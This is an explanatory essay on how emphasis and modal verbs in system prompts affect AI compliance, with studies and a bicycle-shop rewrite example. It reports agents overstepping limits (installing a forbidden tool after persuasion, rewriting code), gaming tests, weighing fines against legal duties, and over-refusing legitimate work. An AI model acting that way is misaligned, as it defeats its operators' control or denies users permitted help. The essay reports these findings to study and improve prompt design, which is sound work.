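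What a model should do also depends on how much harm a mistake would cause. Following a rule strictly is better if the expected harm from breaking a strict rule exceeds the expected harm from applying a loose one too rigidly. The heavy user capitalizes 18 strict rules and 56 loose ones, so a capitalized rule has a 24% chance of being strict, and the first mistake must be more than about three times as harmful as the second to justify following it strictly (56 / 18 ≈ 3.1). A model should therefore still respect "NEVER delete customer records" from a writer who capitalizes nearly everything, since deleting the records would be far worse than asking an unnecessary question. It should give much less weight to the same writer's "NEVER use bullet points" when a user asks for a list.

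### Can a model know a writer's habits?

One objection to this arithmetic is that a model usually can't determine whether 69% or 24% is the right figure, because it has only one prompt and no record of which rules the writer enforced in the past.

The rest of the prompt often helps show whether a capitalized rule is strict. The selective writer capitalizes 26% of her rules, and the heavy user capitalizes 74% of his. If a model considers the two writers equally likely before reading the prompt and then sees a single capitalized rule, the chance that the rule is strict is 36%. If three other rules are also capitalized, the writer is almost certainly the heavy user, and the chance falls to 25%. If the other three are all plain, it rises to 64%. These figures assume that each writer decides about each rule separately, but they show that even a short prompt can contain useful evidence.

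It helps to check what the capitalized rules are about as well as how many there are, because a writer who capitalizes a few rules at random will look selective. Capitals probably mark serious risks if they fall on rules about sharing addresses and revealing passwords, but personal dislikes if they fall on rules about sign-offs and exclamation marks. Real prompts can also have several authors, as Anthropic found in its staff's sessions with Claude Code, and one author's restraint is little evidence of another's.

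No published experiment appears to test whether models adjust to a writer's capitals in this way, but models can adjust how they read "must". Park and colleagues compared six models, which without examples judged an average of 88% of everyday sentences with a modal verb to express an obligation. When the prompt included two examples of obligations and two of non-obligations, and asked the models to explain their reasoning, the average fell to 28%. For sentences about real duties, it stayed at 95%. But those examples were labelled with the correct answers, and the rules in a prompt aren't labelled to show which ones the writer would bend.

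### Whose "must" is it?

A reader can't tell from a rule's strictness where the obligation comes from. "You MUST use British spelling" most naturally expresses what the writer wants, so the obligation disappears if she changes her mind. "Dosages MUST be checked against the label" reflects a standard that doesn't depend on her. If she deleted the sentence, a wrong dose would still harm a patient, and a pharmacist would still have a duty to check.

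Linguists have studied this difference in deontic modals, verbs that express obligation or permission. Verstraete (2001), in *Subjective and objective modality*, gives "you must not include me in your plan of action" as an example of a speaker's wish. By contrast, the statement that an object must reach about 17,500 miles per hour to enter orbit expresses a necessity that doesn't depend on the speaker. John Lyons, whose account Verstraete discusses, distinguished orders that create an obligation from statements that one exists.

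Verstraete counts four competing proposals for where to draw the boundary among the English modals. Ninan (2005), in *Two Puzzles About Deontic Necessity*, argues that simple sentences with "must" have the force of an imperative. One of his reasons is that a speaker can't comfortably say that someone must do something and then deny that they will. If Ninan is right, the dosage sentence also works as an order, even though the reason for obeying it does not come from the writer.

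Context can also reverse the usual readings. British spelling may be a publisher's house style, which the writer is passing on but didn't choose. The dosage rule may belong to a hospital role-playing game with no real patients.

Capitals can't settle which reading is right. *On the pragmatics of modal verbs* (Depraetere, 2017) treats a modal's strength and its subjective or objective reading as separate effects of context. Capitals bear on strength, because they show that the writer feels strongly or wants the model to act as if she did. A writer can feel that strongly about spelling as well as about medicine.

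Emphasis doesn't show how far a rule extends, but the reason for the rule often does. The spelling rule is probably about the writer's own prose, so it shouldn't alter a quotation from an American newspaper. It certainly shouldn't alter a web page's style sheet, where changing "color" to "colour" would stop that line of code from working. The dosage rule protects patients, so it may apply beyond its literal wording, for example to a table that lists milligrams without using the word "dosage".

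### Taste as duty, and duty as taste

A model can mistake a writer's strong preference for a moral or professional norm. If told that it "MUST use British spelling", it might refuse to help an American user write a job application in American English, or warn the user that "organize" is unprofessional. The writer of the instruction only wanted consistent spelling in articles.

Park and colleagues found that many models classified "I must happily attend the pride parade" as an obligation, though the speaker is expressing enthusiasm. In their preprint *The Deontic Gap*, Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026) suggest a possible source of such mistakes. They found that AI-generated text used "should" and "have to" less than human writing did, but "must" at least as often. They attribute the pattern to the formal prose in models' training data, where "must" often has an institutional tone. A model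 that had mostly learned the word from regulations and manuals might mistake a writer's personal preference for an institutional rule. But the study only measured how models use these words, not how they interpret them.

The opposite error is to treat a real standard as the developer's personal preference. If a nurse in a hurry asks the model to skip the label, a model that treats the dosage rule this way may let her waive it because she has a good reason. Removing the capitals from such a rule to keep a model from overapplying it could make this error more likely, unless something else in the prompt shows that the standard is real.

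A general policy on capitals can't fix both errors, because a model that follows all capitalized rules more strictly will waive fewer dosage checks but also impose British spelling on more job applications.

### How models rank "must", "should" and "may"

No published study appears to have asked people and models to rank all three words on the same sentences. Park and colleagues come closest, but they left out "may" because it usually conveys permission. The models they tested judged everyday sentences to be obligations 86% of the time with "must", 83% with "ought to", 79% with "should" and 64% with "have to". Their paper lists the same order as the human ranking, but that order seems to come from the linguistic literature. The 100 people in their survey saw only sentences with and without "must".

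In sentences about real duties, adding "must" raised human participants' average obligation rating by 1.06 points and GPT-4o's by 4.65. These increases may not be directly comparable, because the paper describes the scale as 0 to 5 in one place and says in another that people used 1 to 5. If both descriptions are right, the gap is still large, since adding "must" to everyday sentences raised people's ratings by 36% of their scale and GPT-4o's by 96% of its scale.

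Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, measured what models do when a rule's verb changes. Twelve models played a purchasing assistant told to watch costs. Their system prompt also mentioned a state environmental regulation on purchases over $1,000. Depending on the version, the prompt said that buyers must use certified suppliers, should use them, or were only recommended to use them. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. The table shows how often six of the models chose a certified supplier when the prompt mentioned no fine. The last row is the average for all twelve models, calculated from the published results.

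| Model | "Must use" | "Should use" | "Recommends" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 92% | 88% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 96% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 100% | 46% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 8% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 54% | 58% | 36% |
| Average of all twelve | 94.5% | 92.5% | 66.6% |

The models hardly distinguished "must" from "should", and the 2-point difference between the averages could be chance. They distinguished "should" from "recommends" much more sharply, although Bradner defines "SHOULD" and "RECOMMENDED" as synonyms. The models had no reason to apply that definition, since the prompt didn't invoke it, and in ordinary English "should" sounds firmer than "recommends". Each single-model figure rests on at most 25 trials, so only large gaps such as Grok's mean much.

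A strong verb didn't always make a model follow a rule. Under "must use", Gemini 3 Flash chose the certified supplier 100% of the time, but this fell to 24% when the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. The certified supplier cost $2,400 more than the cheapest alternative, so Gemini seems to have treated the possible fine as an acceptable cost of ignoring a legal duty.

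Okamoto and colleagues count every uncertified purchase as noncompliance, which is reasonable for "must" but doubtful for "recommends". A human buyer told to save money might well decline a recommendation that nearly doubled the bill. Grok, which complied 8% of the time, may have read the word correctly, while GPT-OSS-120B, which complied 100% of the time, may have treated advice as an order. The study has no human buyers for comparison.

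## What can a prompt writer do in place of emphasis?

A prompt writer can often replace emphasis with information that capitals don't convey, such as why a rule exists, when it applies and which rule takes priority in a conflict. The evidence is strongest for stating priorities, since one plain sentence doing so reversed the behavior of two coding agents. The advice to give reasons is based mostly on developers' experience.

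### Reasons

One of Anthropic's examples replaces "NEVER use ellipses" with an explanation that a text-to-speech engine will read the response aloud and won't be able to pronounce ellipses. The new version still contains "never", in lowercase, so the rule is as strict as before, but the model can now infer where it applies. Emoji might cause the same problem, for example, although the rule doesn't mention them. If the user asks for code to save in a file, the three dots that some programming languages use are harmless, because nobody will hear them.

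Anthropic says that Claude "can generalize from the explanation", but gives no test results. For Fable 5.1, it provides a long block of instructions to stop the model from asking permission during unattended work. It reports that much of the effect comes from the opening, which gives no order but describes the situation by telling the model that the user isn't watching. Anthropic publishes no figures for this either.

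Mintlify's *Best Practices for Skill Development* quotes a skill for writing other skills, which recommends explaining why things matter "in lieu of heavy-handed musty MUSTs". The sample printed with this advice tells the model to "ALWAYS" use an exact report template and "NEVER" deviate from it, without giving a reason.

Research offers indirect support for giving the reason behind a rule. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that models considered a rule's purpose as well as its text when judging whether someone had broken it. They might also use a purpose stated in a prompt. But *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) found that models overwhelmingly refused to make exceptions to stated policies, even where people would. Further training on people's decisions helped most, and OpenAI's models improved after just 50 examples that included explanations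 as well as yes-or-no answers. Because the explanations were part of the training, this doesn't show that a reason in a prompt would work as well. No controlled experiment appears to have compared a rule in a prompt with the same rule plus its reason.

### Conditions

A prompt writer can state when an instruction applies, so that the model doesn't have to infer the condition. "Use this tool when a question needs current prices" rules out a search for the number of grams in a kilogram, while putting "CRITICAL" in front of the tool's name does not. *Test, then Route* found that models carry out conditional rules in two separate steps, first testing the condition and then choosing the action.

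A sample rule in OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.5 tells the model to start with one broad search and "make another retrieval call only when" one of five conditions holds, for example when a required date is missing. The rule also lists bad reasons for searching again, such as improving the phrasing. A sample prompt in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* similarly lists when the model should stop and ask the user, such as before an irreversible action.

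In *AgentGuard*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested rules written in a fixed form. Each rule states when it applies, what not to do, any exception and what to do instead. For example, when a task requires fixing a bug that a test has exposed, the agent must not change the test to make it pass, unless the task asks for a corrected test. It should fix the program instead.

Dai and Wang derived 15 such rules from 461 records of coding agents' failures. They then ran Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 new tasks, three times with the rules and three times without. Each task included a step meant to provoke a mistake. The rules cut the share of runs with abnormal behavior from 69.0% to 26.7% and raised the share of successfully completed tasks from 21.7% to 35.0%.

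The main remaining problem was over-refusal. Assuming no abnormal run counted as a success, the share of runs that were neither abnormal nor successful rose from 9.3% to 38.3%, so even rules with written exceptions seem to have made the agent too cautious. The experiment didn't test the rules without their conditions, so it can't show how much the conditions contributed.

Spelling out a decision rule doesn't always help. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) added the rule for a poker strategy to three models' prompts, but this didn't reliably make any of them follow the strategy better.

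Developers and researchers also disagree about whether to phrase a rule positively. Anthropic recommends telling Claude what to do instead of what not to do. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that compliance was 9.3 percentage points lower for rules that went against a model's coding habits, and suggests that "use X" may be easier to follow than "do not use Y". But Dai and Wang cite research in which prohibitions worked better than positive guidance for coding agents, though their own format includes both.

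### Exceptions and priorities

When two rules in capitals conflict, the capitals don't show which one takes priority, but a prompt writer can make that clear by stating an exception. In its prompt block for unattended work, Anthropic tells Fable 5.1 to proceed without asking, then adds a paragraph labeled "Exception:" for when users are only describing a problem or thinking out loud. In those cases, the model should report its findings and stop.

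*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* reports the strongest experiment on priorities. The researchers built 40 small projects in which the instruction file specified one coding convention and the existing code used another. Claude Code and Codex CLI added a feature to each project, with and without an extra sentence in the user's own instruction file. The sentence told the agents to follow the existing code if it disagreed with the documentation, and to report any inconsistencies.

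The agents' choices matched the existing code 4.2% of the time without the sentence and 91.4% of the time with it. Without the sentence, Codex CLI also rewrote existing code to match the outdated file in 20 of its 80 runs, breaking the project's own tests in 17 of them, but it made no such rewrites when the sentence was included.

The sentence contained no capitals for emphasis. Claude Code's "IMPORTANT" notice appeared in both conditions, but it applied to both the user's file and the project's file, so it couldn't settle a conflict between them. Codex CLI adds no such notice, yet without the sentence it followed the outdated file in 93.9% of its choices, compared with 86.4% for Claude Code.

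The request to report inconsistencies might have contributed to the effect. That is unlikely for Claude Code, which had already pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs without being asked and usually followed the file anyway. Codex CLI had mentioned it in only 2 of 80 runs, so the request may have helped there.

A prompt writer doesn't have to resolve every conflict between instructions. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, one file required a tracking comment inside every function and another banned such comments. The ban had no detectable effect on how often Claude Code added the tracking comment. The requirement was more specific than the ban and gave a reason, an internal code audit, but the experiment didn't test whether either feature caused the result.

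### An emphatic prompt, rewritten

Suppose a bicycle shop has an assistant that answers customers by text message. The table rewrites its system prompt line by line.

| Original | Rewritten | What the new line preserves |
|---|---|---|
| "CRITICAL: You MUST check the stock tool!" | "Check the stock tool when a customer asks whether an item is available or how soon it can arrive." | Checks that affect the answer |
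| "NEVER use bullet points." | "Replies go out as text messages, which can't display lists, so write in sentences." | Readable messages |
| "ALWAYS keep replies under 50 words." | "Keep replies under 50 words. If a safety warning won't fit, include it and go over." | Short replies, except when safety matters more |
| "NEVER offer discounts." | "Don't offer discounts, except 10% to customers with a student card." | The ban, for everyone else |
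| "NEVER reveal another customer's order." | "Never reveal another customer's order, even to someone who claims to be a relative." | A ban without exceptions |

The last line keeps "never" because the shop means it literally, and the added words close a likely loophole. Anthropic's sample text on children's medicine, mentioned earlier, also limits its strict rule to cases where the person says the medicine is for a child, then explains that a small error can seriously harm an infant.

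The rewritten prompt is about three times as long, and writing it requires knowing what the shop wants. If the owner wanted every reply to mention stock to encourage sales, the first new line would be wrong. Someone who inherits an emphatic prompt may need to ask its author before rewriting it.

### A test with four rates

The shop's two prompts differ in more than emphasis. To test emphasis alone, a tester can put "CRITICAL:" in front of the new first line and compare that version with the plain one.

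The tester writes one set of questions that need a stock check, such as "Do you have 28-inch inner tubes?", and another set that don't, such as "What does a derailleur do?" The model answers both sets several times under each version of the prompt, with all other settings the same, and the tester counts the replies that involved a stock check.

| Invented result | Checks when needed | Checks when not needed |
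|---|---|---|
| Plain | 92% | 10% |
| Marked | 96% | 20% |

The label's value depends on the shop's mix of questions. If 300 of every 1,000 questions need a check, the label adds 12 useful checks and 70 needless ones, so it is worth keeping only if missing a needed check is at least about six times as bad as running a needless one.

The number of replies needed per version to detect a change from rate p₁ to rate p₂ is roughly:

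n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the change. For a rise in needless checks from 10% to 20%, n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196, so the tester needs about 200 replies per version to questions that don't need a check. Four cells of 200 make 800 replies in all. The rise from 92% to 96% is smaller and would take about 550 replies per version to detect, so failing to detect it with 200 wouldn't show that the label does no good.

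Much smaller tests are common. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of coding agents at security boundaries, used 15 runs per boundary and says that this was too few to support a statistical conclusion.

Repeated answers to one question tend to agree, so the tester should also vary the questions. Suppose the tester gets 200 replies from each version of the prompt by asking 40 questions five times each, and the correlation between repeats is 0.3. Each version's compliance rate is then only about as precise as one from 91 independent replies, since 200 / (1 + 4 × 0.3) ≈ 91. Asking both versions the same questions recovers some of the lost precision. This matters because compliance can vary widely between tasks. In the configuration-file study, it differed by 26.2 percentage points between two of the coding tasks.

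### Running it on an older and a newer model

Running the same test on both models distinguishes between the two explanations of overtriggering given earlier. The plain version measures each model's baseline, and the change in log-odds between versions measures how much that model responds to the marker.

Suppose the marker raises needless checks from 2% to 4% on the older model and from 10% to 20% on the newer one. The newer model's increase is five times as large in percentage points, but the increases in log-odds are similar, at about 0.7 for the older model and 0.8 for the newer. The models differ mainly in how often they make needless checks without the marker, so the newer model will still make them in 10% of cases after the shop removes it. A rise from 2% to 20% on the newer model would have increased the log-odds by 2.5, indicating a stronger response to the marker.

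Comparing two responses takes more data than detecting one. The standard error of the difference between them is √(Σ 1 / [n p(1 − p)]), where the sum covers all four rates. With 200 replies per rate, the standard error in the first example is about 0.7, so the test would reliably detect only differences of about 2 or more in log-odds. The tester should also try more than one effort level, because Anthropic warns that a level with the same name doesn't mean the same amount of thinking on different models.

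### When emphasis is worth keeping

Weaker models may still need firm wording. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) tested system prompts that conflicted with a user's request, at three levels of strictness. Qwen 3 235B followed the system prompt 33.1% of the time at the least strict level, 70.6% at the second and 82.0% at the strictest. GPT 5.4 already followed it 98.4% of the time at the least strict level, so it had almost no room to improve. The strictest wording wasn't always best, since DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 88.6% at the second level to 41.1% at the third. The levels differed in what the prompt said, so these results support firm instructions more than capital letters.

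Anthropic's *Skill authoring best practices* says instructions that work perfectly for Opus might need more detail for Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model. A company that sends easy requests to a small model and hard ones to a large one may therefore need two versions of the same rule.

Emphasis can also single out a truly strict rule if it is rare, as in the earlier example of the selective writer. The bicycle shop could reasonably capitalize "NEVER" in its rule about other customers' orders if no other line used capitals. Anthropic makes a similar exception in its advice on skills for its Claude 5 models, warning against overconstraining them ["except in highly important areas"](#).

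Removing emphasis can make a model start skipping needed actions again. If deleting "CRITICAL" cuts useful checks from 96% to 70%, the prompt writer should restore it or find another remedy. For Fable 5.1, which searches less at low effort, Anthropic suggests raising the effort or giving an instruction with a condition and a reason. The instruction is to search for names the model doesn't confidently recognize and names in fast-moving fields, because partial knowledge can make an outdated answer sound authoritative.

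### Limits that wording can't guarantee

If a limit must never fail, software should enforce it. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent with a general instruction to be resourceful and a specific one not to install a certain tool. After reading forwarded content, the agent installed the tool, and later explained that the benefits were surely high enough to invalidate the order to stand down. Capital letters might have made the installation less likely, but they couldn't have blocked it.

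The bicycle shop can keep its customers' orders private by having the lookup program return only those of the signed-in customer. The model can't reveal an order it never receives, however a customer words the request. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* found that coding agents treated a file of rules as advice, and it likewise recommends a gate, meaning software that blocks forbidden actions.

Programs can check many ordinary rules too. *ContextCov* (2026) turns written instructions into automatic checks that give a coding agent immediate feedback. One of its motivating examples is the instruction file for Microsoft's VS Code editor, which uses "NEVER" to forbid a particular command for compiling certain files. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* found that, in real projects, scripts could check most explicit instructions whose results are visible in the code.

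Software can also apply a rule too widely. A gate that blocks every file deletion will block the ones users ask for, unless its programmer adds exceptions. Gates therefore suit limits that a programmer can define exactly, such as whose orders the assistant may see. The shop still has to explain in the prompt when a safety warning justifies going over 50 words.
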